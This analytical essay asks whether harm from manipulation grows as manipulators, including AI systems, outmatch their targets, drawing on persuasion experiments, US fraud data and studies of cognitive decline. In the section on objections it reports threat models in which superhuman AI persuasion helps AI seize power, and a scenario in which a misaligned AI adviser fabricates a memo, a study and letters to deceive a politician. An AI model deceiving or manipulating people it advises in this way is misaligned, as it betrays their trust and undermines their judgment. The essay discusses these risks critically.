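# Does the harm of manipulation grow with the manipulator's capability advantage?

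## The argument that people who survive human manipulation will survive AI manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. People persuade one another every day in shops, at work, in politics and at home. In the past few years, computer programs have begun to do it too. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can hold a written conversation on almost any subject, and whoever runs it can instruct it to persuade the other person.

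Researchers disagree about what would happen if an AI system became much better at manipulation than any human has ever been. Some expect serious danger. Others argue that people already live among liars, advertisers and demagogues and mostly come through it, so they would come through AI manipulation too. This survival argument is intuitive and may be right, but it conflates four things that can vary separately: how skilled a manipulator is, how far it outmatches its target, how much it changes the target's mind, and how much harm follows.

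### A salesman and a swindler

Suppose a nurse goes to buy a used car. The salesman shows her the service history and tells her that this model burns less fuel than her old one. She can check both claims, and if she buys because of them, he has persuaded her with reasons. Then he mentions that another buyer is coming at four o'clock. There is no other buyer. Now he is manipulating her, since manipulation is influence that works by deceiving the target or exploiting a weakness instead of giving reasons the target could inspect and accept. (The target is just the person someone is trying to persuade or manipulate.)

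A week later the nurse's cousin answers an online advert for a similar car. The seller has no car but is friendly, sends photographs copied from a dealer's website, asks for a £1,000 deposit and vanishes.

Skill is how much a persuader moves a typical target under fixed conditions, so a fair comparison of the two men would give them the same customers, the same car and the same twenty minutes. Capability advantage is the gap between the manipulator's relevant abilities and the target's, so it can change even when the manipulator's skill doesn't. The salesman's advantage shrinks if the nurse brings along her brother, the mechanic, and the swindler's grows if he finds a target who is exhausted, lonely or new to the country.

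How much a manipulator changes someone's mind also doesn't determine how much harm results. The salesman may turn a firm no into an enthusiastic yes and do no harm, because the nurse drives the car happily for ten years. The swindler may leave the cousin full of doubts and still take £1,000.

Some philosophers would say that the salesman has already harmed the nurse, even if the car is good. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) explains that many accounts of manipulation place some of the harm in the process itself, because manipulation fails to respect the target's capacity to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports the common view that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. The survival argument sets this kind of wrong aside and concerns the damage that comes afterwards, such as lost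 savings, ruined health, or power in the hands of someone who should not have it.

The line between legitimate influence and manipulation is also less clear than the car story suggests. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds no consensus definition of manipulation, with competing definitions based on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Intent is hard to judge even for the salesman, who may half believe in his four o'clock buyer, and harder for a chatbot. Covertness is also hard to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science on risks from general-purpose AI, describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, but acknowledges that it is hard to separate from legitimate influence.

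Writers on the two sides of the dispute mean different things by "persuasion". Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as its opposite. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, uses it for "directed manipulation and social influence" of nearly every sort, including lies, true but selective facts, emotional pressure, flattery that a system has learned in training, and changing what people expect others to do. The definition excludes only crude threats and crude bribes. Much of the disagreement is therefore about different abilities. Someone could consistently hold that AI will never argue much better than a good barrister but will become far better at influencing people by other means.

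### The four premises

Set out in full, the survival argument runs like this.

1. People face constant manipulation by other people and suffer little lasting damage from it.
2. Human manipulators differ widely in skill, yet the damage they do differs little.
3. What holds within the human range of skill also holds beyond it.
4. AI manipulators differ from human ones only in skill.

Therefore more capable AI manipulators will do little more damage than human manipulators do already.

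The argument can be pictured as a graph with skill on the horizontal axis and damage on the vertical axis. If the premises are true, the line is low (premise 1), nearly flat (premise 2), and stays flat beyond the range of the human data (premise 3), and AI falls on the same line (premise 4).

In conversation, people usually claim only that most human manipulation does little harm. This proves very little about AI, because perhaps most manipulation is harmless only because most manipulators are mediocre, in which case better ones would do much more damage. The argument depends on the further claim that harm does not rise with the manipulator's skill. That claim is much harder to establish, because it requires comparing the damage done by good and bad manipulators who had similar opportunities.

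Extrapolating from human manipulators to more capable AI ones runs into what statisticians call range restriction, which is the difficulty of judging a relationship from cases that span only a narrow part of it. Forty years of roofs surviving ordinary gales is very little evidence that they would survive a hurricane. If the most and least skilled human persuaders are fairly close together on some wider scale, the harm they do would look about the same across that range, whether or not harm rises sharply at higher levels of skill.

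Probably the best reply in defense of the survival argument is that nobody seems to have found words that reliably make strangers hand over their fortunes. People have been searching for thousands of years, the rewards are enormous, and a trick that worked reliably would spread. This suggests that the limit lies in the listener, in which case it would bind an AI too. But the inference depends on how thorough the search was. Human persuaders can try only a few approaches on a few people, and they remember only some of what happened. A system that could run millions of conversations and learn from all of them might find things they missed.

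### Who argues for it

The four-premise version is a reconstruction, since no single published work appears to state all of it. In *Sophistry on Steroids*, the philosopher Robin McKenna remarked that, to McKenna's knowledge, no one had defended in print even the milder position that AI adds little to existing tools of mass persuasion. But parts of the argument do have defenders, some of them prominent.

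The most quoted piece is an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as a transformative but ordinary technology, like electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor think machines far outperform people at relatively few real tasks, mostly ones like chess where speed matters. They expect no such gap in forecasting or persuasion, because outcomes there depend heavily on chance that no amount of ability can remove, which they call "irreducible error", and they believe human performance is already close to the limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams of humans with simple automated tools, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

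The words about self-interest matter a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that earlier tests of AI persuasion asked participants to give up little or nothing. Some asked people whether they believed a claim at the end of a chat. Others asked them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which plenty of people would do unprompted. Such tests don't show whether AI can talk someone into doing something dangerous. For the same reason, recent results do not settle the prediction either way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, but the study measured policy opinions and donations of up to £1.

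This prediction is close to premise 3 but makes a different claim. Premise 3 grants that an AI might be far more skilled than any human and says that the damage would stay flat regardless. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI could be much more skilled than the best humans. Their version has two advantages, since it needs no extrapolation about harm and an experiment could refute it outright. They admit that it is unclear how much the prediction should allow for minor human limitations, and their example for persuasion is limited patience. That limitation may not be minor, because a fraudster who never gets bored, never sleeps and is still pleasant on the two-hundredth message has an advantage that matters to the victim.

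McKenna comes closer to making the full argument. Drawing on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's evolutionary account, McKenna argues that humans are generally vigilant about whom they believe, so influencing them is inherently difficult, perhaps so difficult that no future technology will change it much. This supports the view that manipulation has little effect now and gives a reason to expect the same from more capable manipulators. McKenna still worries that a few rich actors could flood public debate with persuasive AI, but that worry is about the quantity of persuasion.

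Simon and Sacha Altay apply the argument to elections in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), where they argue that mass persuasion is hard whatever tools the persuader uses. They cite a review of 40 field experiments on American general elections in which the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero. Well-funded professionals ran those campaigns, so the result is roughly what one would expect from premise 2. But adverts and leaflets are a weak test of what a long private conversation can do, and a general election campaign usually has an opposing campaign countering its messages.

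On premise 4, the psychologist Tom Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that AI does nothing superhuman and only scales up talking, which used to require a person at the other end. In an earlier post, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, Kapoor and Narayanan likewise wrote that generative AI lowers costs for people who spread disinformation but gives them no new capabilities. Both claims play down AI's skill, but they support premise 4 less than they seem to, because a manipulator that costs almost nothing to run differs from a human one even if it is no more skilled.

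### The case against

In a December 2026 article for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Linch agrees with sceptics that today's systems fall within the human range, but argues that they could soon go well past it. Linch sorts human ability into crude tiers, from the median person through the median professional to the peak, with examples such as Bill Clinton in a room with voters and Zhou Enlai in a negotiation. Linch uses "superhuman" to mean meaningfully better than the peak on several dimensions. The definition doesn't require hypnosis or arguments that nobody can resist, so sceptics who object to those ideas are not addressing Linch's claim.

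According to Linch, persuasion at that level would be a key ability in many of the earliest and most likely ways AI systems could seize power from humans. It could also do great damage without a takeover, for instance by leaving people with false beliefs when they most need true ones, or by locking in preferences they would have dropped on reflection. Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely than before that such persuasion will arrive before AI research is fully automated.

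The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* makes a different objection. It responds to a friend of the writer who held something like the survival view. The friend argued that power is roughly an efficient market, in which people adapt to new tricks and society pushes back, whereas a computer can be fine one minute and hacked the next. The essay offers Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte as counterexamples. It argues that if humans have talked and schemed their way to control of a nation, an AI could do the same without unheard-of powers. It could back many ambitious humans, drop the ones who fail and wait for a crisis.

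This challenges both premises 1 and 2. Even if the typical encounter with a manipulator does "little lasting damage", the total damage could be great if a handful of encounters account for most of the suffering. It is also difficult to maintain that damage differs little across manipulators when they include both car salesmen and Hitler, unless persuasive skill had nothing to do with the difference in damage.

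Defenders of the survival argument can say that skill at manipulation had less to do with dictators' rise than people think, and that a war or a slump brought them to power. The essay does not fully rebut this. It observes that dictators were unusually explicit about wanting power, some of them in print years beforehand, and takes that as a sign that they were steering towards it. But it also grants that most people with such ambitions fail. We cannot learn how much skill raised the odds by studying only those who succeeded. We would need to compare equally ambitious and equally lucky people who differed in skill, and history does not provide such a clean comparison.

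The essay also cites "AI psychosis", in which someone's long involvement with a chatbot is accompanied by delusions and sometimes a wrecked life. The author concedes that the sufferers are probably more mentally ill than average, so the capability advantage was wide because of the target's condition. These cases show that some people are not safe from present systems, but the author only conjectures that better systems would affect more resilient people.

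A further objection is that a manipulative AI would be less like a salesman than like a trusted adviser. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a busy politician whose AI system has given excellent advice for years. One day it reports that a longtime human adviser is working against the politician. The report is false, but AI systems also produced the supporting memo, the think-tank study and many of the letters from constituents, and the last time the politician ignored the AI's advice, it cost the state $40 million. People are wary of salesmen, but they have good reason to believe a source that is nearly always right, and a politician who checks everything will fall behind rivals who do not.

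If that is how AI manipulation would work, premise 4 fails, since the AI would differ from the salesman in its relationship to the target as well as its skill. The scenario rests on heavy assumptions, which its author states: the AI is trying to deceive, nobody has installed safeguards, and rival systems do not expose the lie. The author expects such an AI to get most people to believe something slightly crazy, but not that one plus one is three.

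### How experiments measure persuasion

Most of the evidence available to either side comes from experiments with a common design. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, participants in Britain first rated their agreement with a policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, or to a control group. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the same proposal again.

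The experiment has a control group because ratings can change for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as people getting tired or thinking harder about the question the second time. Control participants also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral, non-political topic, so chatting itself could not explain a difference between the groups. If, for example, average agreement rises from 40 to 50 among participants who talked to a persuader and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the effect is 8 percentage points (pp). The real analysis follows the same idea with finer adjustments.

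Ordinary members of the public, paid to act as persuaders, shifted opinions by an average of 4.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.3 to 6.1, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. An average shift of 5 points could come from everybody moving 5 points or from one person in ten moving 50, so the figure is not the percentage of people who changed sides. Simon compares a ten-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

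Some studies report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 30 points on the 0 to 100 scale, a 6-point effect equals 0.2 standard deviations. This conversion lets researchers compare results from a 100-point scale with results from a seven-point one. However, the same shift in points looks bigger on a topic where people mostly agree, because the spread is smaller.

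People can easily change their ratings, so some experiments measure behaviour. In a later part of their work, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. An effect of 1 percentage point means that participants donated an average of one extra penny each.

A design like this measures skill fairly well, because it holds the audience, topics and setting fixed and uses random assignment to control for other differences. It is much less informative about harm, because the participants have agreed to take part and are paid for it, so the persuader never has to win their attention, and none of them lose their savings if they are persuaded.

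### From a changed mind to a loss

A simple formula shows what else is needed:

expected harm = people reached × share who engage × change in the chance of a harmful act × loss per act

Engagement here means that a target who has been reached pays attention and keeps the exchange going. In an invented example, a fraudster messages 1,000,000 people and 2 per cent engage, resulting in 20,000 conversations. Each conversation raises the chance that the person sends money by 5 percentage points, so there are 1,000 extra payments. At £1,000 each, the harm comes to £1 million.

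| What changes | Engagement | Change in chance of paying | Loss per payment | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 5 points | £1,000 | £1 million |
| Effect doubles | 2% | 10 points | £1,000 | £2 million |
| Engagement rises tenfold | 20% | 5 points | £1,000 | £10 million |
| Engagement, effect and loss all double | 4% | 10 points | £2,000 | £8 million |

The 5 points in the table are points of probability, which are not directly interchangeable with the points of agreement in the experiments. For example, someone may rate an investment 20 points more favorably and be no more likely to wire the money.

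The formula gives sceptics a better argument than the claim that skill stays flat. If AI turns out to be twice as persuasive as the best humans and the other terms don't change, harm only doubles. Simon argues that those other terms are harder to increase, since getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues say something similar about their own results. They note that exposure to messages varies far more than the persuasiveness of each message, and that fifteen minutes of sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid study.

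But the terms are not independent, as the last row of the table is meant to suggest. Getting a stranger to reply takes persuasion, so a more skilled manipulator should also see higher engagement, and may be able to ask for larger sums. The politician's trusted adviser has full engagement before the deception begins. Lower costs can also increase harm, because a fraudster who can send ten times as many messages for the same money, to people who are as likely to respond, does ten times the harm without becoming more skilled.

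Every term also has an upper limit. Engagement and the chance of paying cannot exceed 100 per cent, so with a million people reached and £1,000 at stake for each, the largest possible loss is £1 billion, a thousand times that of the starting case. Human fraudsters operate far below such limits, and how much closer a better manipulator could get is an empirical question.

The formula describes fraud fairly well, because one victim's loss adds to another's. It works poorly for the dangers that Linch and *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describe. A general deciding whether to join a coup wants to know what the other generals will do, and a manipulator who changes that expectation in a few people may change the outcome for a whole country. The average loss per act doesn't mean much when manipulating so few people can have such a large effect.

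## Who loses money to fraud, and how much

The survival argument starts from the premise that people constantly face manipulation by other people and suffer little lasting damage from it. Fraud is the easiest place to check this premise, because swindlers are clearly manipulating their victims, and the victims can usually state the damage in money. The best figures at hand come from the United States, where two federal agencies collect complaints and the Federal Reserve surveys the public.

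### Complaints and surveys

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, pools fraud reports from many organisations in one database. According to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, consumers filed 3 million reports in 2025 and put their losses at $15.9 billion. Reported losses have risen nearly 430 per cent since 2020. Investment scams account for about half of the losses. Imposter scams, in which scammers pose as a bank, a company or a government office, make up about a third of the reports but only $3.5 billion of the losses.

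Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $20.9 billion in losses from all online crime in 2025, up 26 per cent in a year. Fraud made up $17.7 billion of that. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts the number of fraud complaints at about 453,000, an average of roughly $39,000 each. AARP, the American organisation for older people, points out that the two agencies' data overlap, so adding their totals would count some losses twice.

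People who complain to the FBI are not typical fraud victims, and a survey of the general public gave very different results. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that 20 per cent of American adults experienced financial fraud in 2025, but for most of them it involved only a credit card, where the customer rarely has to cover the loss. Eight per cent of adults experienced another kind of fraud. Among those in this group who lost money, the median loss was $500 before any recovery, and one in ten lost $9,000 or more.

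The survey supports the first premise fairly well. Of the adults who experienced non-card fraud, 65 per cent lost money and 35 per cent did not get all of it back, so roughly 3 in every 100 adults had a lasting loss. That figure still includes some cases without manipulation, because the survey groups people who were talked into making a transfer with people whose debit-card details were copied.

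Much of this resilience comes from refunds. The median loss fell from $500 to $30 after banks and others returned what they could. It fell from $300 to nothing for debit cards, but only from $1,200 to $900 for cryptocurrency, where payments are hard to reverse. A defender of the survival argument can fairly count refunds as part of how a society copes with swindlers. But a person who gets the money back has still believed the lie, so a low final loss is weak evidence of how well people's judgment would hold up against a better liar.

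A yearly figure also understates the risk over a lifetime. If fraud took money from a random 3 per cent of adults each year, nearly half of all adults would lose money at least once within 20 years. If swindlers keep returning to the same victims, the losses fall on fewer people, who each lose more. The surveys don't show which is closer to the truth. The Federal Reserve asked only about the most recent incident. The Health and Retirement Study, which has followed older Americans since 1992, records only whether they have been a victim of fraud in the past five years. Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, found that the share answering yes rose from 5.0 per cent in 2008 to 10.2 per cent in 2022. The survey question is vague enough that some people may have counted failed attempts. Repeat fraud is a familiar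 problem, and *Fool Me Once* (Miller, 2024) describes a randomised trial of a mailing designed to protect victims of mail fraud from a second loss.

### A few very large losses

The typical loss is $500, but the total runs to many billions of dollars because a small number of victims lose very large sums. The FTC (2025) calculates in its annual report on older consumers that 13 per cent of the people who reported a loss in 2024 had lost $10,000 or more, and that they accounted for 93 per cent of the money reported lost.

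Losses are just as unevenly distributed among people aged 60 and over. They filed 109,580 reports of losses, totalling nearly $2.4 billion. The average reported loss was about $22,000 and the median was $900. The 5 per cent of reports that involved more than $100,000 accounted for 68 per cent of the money.

Fraud can do a great deal of damage in total even if most people come through it with little. The first premise holds for the typical person, but if the argument's conclusion is about total harm, the premise has to cover total harm as well, and the typical case is a poor guide to the total.

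Between 2020 and 2024, the number of older people reporting losses below $10,000 rose by 39 per cent, while the number reporting losses above $100,000 rose by 351 per cent, from 1,136 to 5,125. Total reported losses quadrupled. Anyone judging by the experiences of friends and neighbours would have noticed little of this. If manipulators became more capable, the pattern might be similar at first, with most encounters as harmless as before but many more ending in catastrophe.

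Better manipulation may not have caused this rise. Older adults' reported losses in cryptocurrency grew more than twentyfold over the same period, so part of the explanation may be that victims can now send large sums abroad within hours. In the harm formula, the loss per act can grow even if the swindler's skill does not change.

### How much goes unreported

An earlier analysis that the FTC cites found that only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. To estimate unreported losses, the FTC relies on a study that matched the customer records of companies it had sued against its complaints database. The study found that 2.0 per cent of victims had complained in cases with an average loss below $1,000, compared with 6.7 per cent in cases with a higher average loss.

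The agency then divides reported losses by the reporting rate. If 2 per cent of small losses reach the database, for instance, $154 million in reported small losses implies about $7.7 billion in actual ones. The agency is unsure what to assume about the largest losses, so it calculates the total under two different assumptions.

| Size of loss | Reported in 2024 | Estimate if 6.7% of the largest losses are reported | Estimate if all of the largest losses are reported |
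|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $176 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Total | $12.7 billion | $196 billion | $31 billion |

The entire gap between the $31 billion and $196 billion estimates comes from the bottom row, losses of $10,000 or more. None of the nine court cases behind the reporting rates had an average loss that high, so the higher estimate applies a reporting rate from smaller frauds to larger ones. The harm data therefore also suffer from range restriction. The lower estimate isn't realistic either, since it assumes that everyone who loses $10,000 or more reports it.

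Other estimates for 2025 fall in between. The Federal Reserve scales up its survey answers to about $100 billion in non-card fraud, of which victims recovered $44 billion. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), from the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, builds on the FBI's figures to reach a total more than seven times what the FBI recorded. That estimate depends on the same sort of guess about victims who don't report. Nearly four in ten victims in the Federal Reserve's survey said they had reported the fraud to the police, a credit bureau or a government agency, although many of those reports may never reach the FTC. If victims reported to the FTC anywhere near that often, the FTC's higher estimate would be several times too large.

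Surveys also have trouble measuring rare, very large losses. One respondent told the Federal Reserve of losing $5 million, and was left out of its tables of typical losses. This is sensible because each respondent represents thousands of people, so that one answer could change a national estimate by billions of dollars. But if a few very large losses make up most of the harm, a survey of ordinary size will either miss them or find one and have to exclude it.

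### The victims who are missing

All of these figures depend on people who are able and willing to answer questions, which exposes them to survivorship bias. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, note that earlier research associates fraud with hospitalisation, loss of independence, depression, suicide and early death. Victims who have died cannot fill in an online questionnaire about household finances, and those who have moved into a nursing home are unlikely to, so the surveys may overstate how well victims cope.

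In the FTC's data, relatives, carers and other third parties filed about 16 per cent of the reports concerning people aged 80 and over. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the age group as a whole. Families may only bother to report large losses, but the figures are also consistent with the people least able to report fraud themselves having lost the most.

Other victims are missing because they don't yet know they are victims. FTC staff phone people who seem to be in the middle of a scam by criminals impersonating the agency, and sometimes struggle to convince them that this call, unlike the earlier ones, is genuine.

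People who see through a swindler can tell others about it. According to Quartz (2026), about four in five people who complained of imposter scams in 2025 had lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700. These figures don't show what share of the people contacted by imposters end up paying, because most people who hang up on a suspicious caller never file a complaint, and neither do most people who pay. Counting the first group would bring the share below one in five, while counting the second would raise it.

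### Different frauds, different victims

Older and younger adults tend to report losing money to different kinds of fraud. The FTC found that in 2024, allowing for the size of each age group, people over 60 were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to a tech-support scam, in which the swindler claims to have found a fault on the victim's computer. They were nearly three times as likely to report losing money to a fake prize or lottery, and 39 per cent more likely to a romance scam. But they were less likely than younger adults to report losses to online shopping fraud, job scams and investment scams.

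Losses vary widely by type of fraud. Fraud.org's *Top Ten Scams of 2025*, which covers complaints to a consumer website, reports a median loss of $2,060 for phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted sender to obtain money or passwords), $15,000 for friendship and romance scams, and $30,000 for investment scams. The frauds with larger losses tend to be ones in which the swindler has weeks to build trust, but also ones in which a large payment seems normal.

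Research linked to AARP and FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, is often cited as finding that victims of investment fraud know more about finance than non-victims do. If that is right, financial knowledge may give people false confidence. Another possible explanation is that people who know nothing about investing seldom have investments, so swindlers don't pitch to them. The fair comparison would be between victims and investors who heard the same pitch and turned it down.

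More recent evidence is mixed. Leguizamon and colleagues cite earlier work in which more educated people were more likely to report fraud over the following four years, which fits the older finding, but education made no clear difference in their own data. Yu and colleagues, working with FINRA's education foundation, tested a fake government agency instead of a fake investment. The people who fell for it scored 7.2 percentage points lower on financial literacy than those who were suspicious. Knowing about finance probably helps people resist some frauds but brings them into contact with other frauds.

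### Do weaker targets fall more easily?

Fraud also offers a way to test whether harm grows with the manipulator's capability advantage, which is larger when the manipulator is more capable or the target is less capable. Nobody can yet observe a swindler far more capable than any human, but swindlers already target people of very different abilities. If harm grows with the advantage, less capable targets should do worse against the same swindler.

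Much of the evidence comes from the Rush Memory and Aging Project, a long-running study of older people around Chicago. In *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons*, Boyle, Yu and colleagues (2012) studied 420 participants without dementia, who had taken memory and reasoning tests every year for an average of five and a half years. The participants then rated their agreement with five statements about themselves and about scams, including one about feeling obliged to answer the phone to unknown callers. The researchers averaged the answers into a susceptibility score on a seven-point scale.

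People whose cognition had declined faster scored as more susceptible to fraud, even after adjustment for age, sex, education and initial level of cognition. The result also held among the 334 people with no cognitive impairment. The effect was small, however. Declining one standard deviation faster had about the same effect as being five years older, which corresponded to only about a tenth of a point on the scale. The scale also relies on people's reports of their own habits, and the study did not observe them facing an actual fraud attempt.

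Similarly, *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* associates vulnerability to phishing with older age, lower cognition and a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. It also describes an earlier study in which older adults with weaker executive function, the ability to plan and control one's thinking, were worse at detecting deception. The association was strongest among people over 80.

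In late 2021, Yu and colleagues ran a mock scam on 644 members of the Rush project, whose average age was nearly 86. They sent each member a letter from an invented "US Retirement Protection Task Force". An agent then phoned each of them up to twice about suspicious activity on their Social Security and Medicare files. An ethics board approved the deception, and the participants did not know about it in advance.

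Of the 644 people, 441 (more than two-thirds) neither answered nor called back. Another 97 talked to the agent but were suspicious, and 106 talked to it without voicing suspicion, which the researchers counted as falling for it. That is a low bar, but about 12 per cent of the 644 gave away personal information, and nearly 5 per cent gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The agent never asked for money, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have paid.

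Because everyone received the same approach, the published counts allow a direct comparison between people with and without dementia.

| | Contacted | Talked to the agent | Fell for it | Share of those who talked | Share of all contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dementia | 82 | 19 | 15 | 79% | 18% |
| Without dementia | 562 | 184 | 91 | 49% | 16% |

People with dementia did much worse once a conversation began, but they were hardly more likely to fall for the scam overall because fewer of them came to the phone. In the harm formula, the wider gap raised the agent's chance of success in each conversation but lowered engagement. Only 19 people with dementia talked to the agent, so the 79 per cent is a rough figure. When Yu and colleagues excluded everyone with dementia, the differences in cognition and financial literacy between those who were suspicious and those who fell for the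 scam were no longer statistically significant, but the difference in scam awareness remained.

The same tension may explain some puzzling results elsewhere. A Japanese study, *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, found no difference in average vulnerability between older people with and without cognitive decline. Among those with decline, people with better cognition were more vulnerable. *Practical judgment in aging* suggests that the relationship could be an inverted U, with the greatest risk among people who have subtle deficits but still manage their own affairs. Someone with severe dementia may be easy to deceive, but a relative may control their money. The inverted U is still a conjecture, because *Practical judgment in aging* found no statistically significant differences between groups in scam susceptibility.

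The evidence on dementia gives some support to the idea that a wider capability gap makes each conversation more dangerous, and anyone defending the survival argument has to explain it away. But it may not fully apply to a more capable manipulator. Dementia widens the gap by removing the target's defences, including the memory of a warning heard last week, while a more skilled manipulator would face a healthy target whose defences still work. However, many people with dementia were protected because they were hard to reach, and there is no reason to expect a more skilled manipulator to be worse at getting people to pick up the phone.

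### Wealth, exposure and loneliness

Comparisons between strong and weak targets are much harder to interpret outside experiments. Older people lose more per fraud than younger people, but they also have more to lose. In the Federal Reserve's survey, one in ten victims aged 60 and over lost at least $15,000, compared with $3,000 for victims under 45. Losses also rise with income. One in ten victims in households earning $100,000 or more lost at least $11,500, compared with $4,750 in households earning less than $50,000.

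Measuring harm in dollars understates the harm fraud does to poorer victims. Adults in the lower income group were more likely to experience non-card fraud (10 per cent compared with 7 per cent). The median loss in that group was $400, but 61 per cent of adults at that income level could not have covered a $500 emergency from savings.

A group may also lose more to fraud because swindlers choose to approach it more often. The FTC found that about 74 per cent of fraud reports from older adults involved no loss, and that older adults reported losing money at a lower rate than younger ones. They may be better at spotting fraud, or more willing to report failed attempts. *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) concludes that research has reached no consensus on whether older people are more vulnerable.

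In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the people who fell for a brief call about Social Security were no lonelier than the others, and had no less education or income. Loneliness is often suggested as a weakness because a lonely person has reason to keep talking and nobody to ask for advice. A brief call may be a poor test of this, and loneliness should matter more in a romance scam that lasts for months. Depression seems to matter. *Cognitive Impairment as A Vulnerability for Exploitation*, a review, describes a study of 4,661 older Americans in which 5.7 per cent of those with clinically significant symptoms of depression experienced fraud, compared with 3.9 per cent of the rest.

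The best way to separate these causes is to assess people first and see who later becomes a victim. Leguizamon and colleagues did this with 304 people, using a six-item questionnaire about how vulnerable they felt in money matters. Four years later, 12.5 per cent of those in the highest-scoring third reported a fraud, compared with 1.9 per cent in the lowest. Age, education and income did not predict fraud, but only 19 people had become victims, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect. On these results, being ten years older could cut the odds of fraud by a third or nearly double them.

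## Why people resist being fooled, and whether that resistance adapts

Most people lose little to swindlers. This supports the survival argument much more strongly if their defences would also work against a manipulator more capable than any they have met. Some psychologists and philosophers think they would, and the most interesting part of their case is about what happens when the defences fail.

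### What people check

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for judging whom and what to believe. They compare this epistemic vigilance to walking down a crowded street. People can walk among strangers without worrying about collisions only because they casually monitor everyone's path and pay more attention when someone looks drunk or aggressive. Similarly, people can trust most of what they hear because they are always checking it a little.

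Some of the checks concern the source. A reliable informant has to be competent (she knows the truth) and benevolent (she intends to share it). Both can vary with the occasion. For example, Joan may be a good guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Children start making these checks early. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before, and four-year-olds expect a dishonest informant to tell them something false.

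Listeners also check the content of a claim. To understand it, a listener has to call up some of what she already believes, so noticing a conflict takes little extra effort. She can then reject the claim, or correct her own belief if she held it only weakly and the source seems authoritative. A speaker she doesn't trust can still persuade her with an argument, by reminding her of other things she believes that support the claim.

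People are bad at spotting lies from the liar's manner. According to Sperber and colleagues, this is true even of trained observers, and even when the liars are three years old. A more capable liar would therefore gain little from controlling its manner better. It would gain more from telling a story that fits what the target already believes, and from having a good reputation.

### Two views of what happens when the checks fail

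Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, developed these ideas in the 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued from evolution that communication survives only if both sides gain from it on average. If listening had usually harmed the listener, people would have evolved to stop listening, much as cave animals lose their sight.

Many people think of persuasion as an arms race, in which manipulators develop better tricks and listeners develop better defences, as with computer viruses and security software. On this view, humans started out gullible and added layers of scepticism over time. If the newest layer fails, because the target is exhausted or the trick is new, the target becomes gullible again.

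In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, Mercier argues that humans started out closed to most messages and opened up to far more kinds only as they became able to check them. Our distant ancestors probably resembled chimpanzees, which respond to few signals and generally ignore a human pointing at something. Mercier compares the change to diet. A koala eats eucalyptus leaves and is rarely tempted by anything else, while an omnivore will try almost anything and so has to be more careful about what makes it ill. If something disrupts the more recent checks, people return to the older, closed state and become stubborn rather than credulous.

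This fallback matters a great deal to the survival argument. If the arms-race view is right, people's record against human manipulators shows only that their defences work against the attackers they have met so far, and gives little reason to expect the same against more capable ones. If Mercier is right, the defences fail safely, because people who feel out of their depth, or who learn that they can no longer tell a trick from the truth, stop changing their minds. A cleverer manipulator would then meet more distrust, and might even do less damage.

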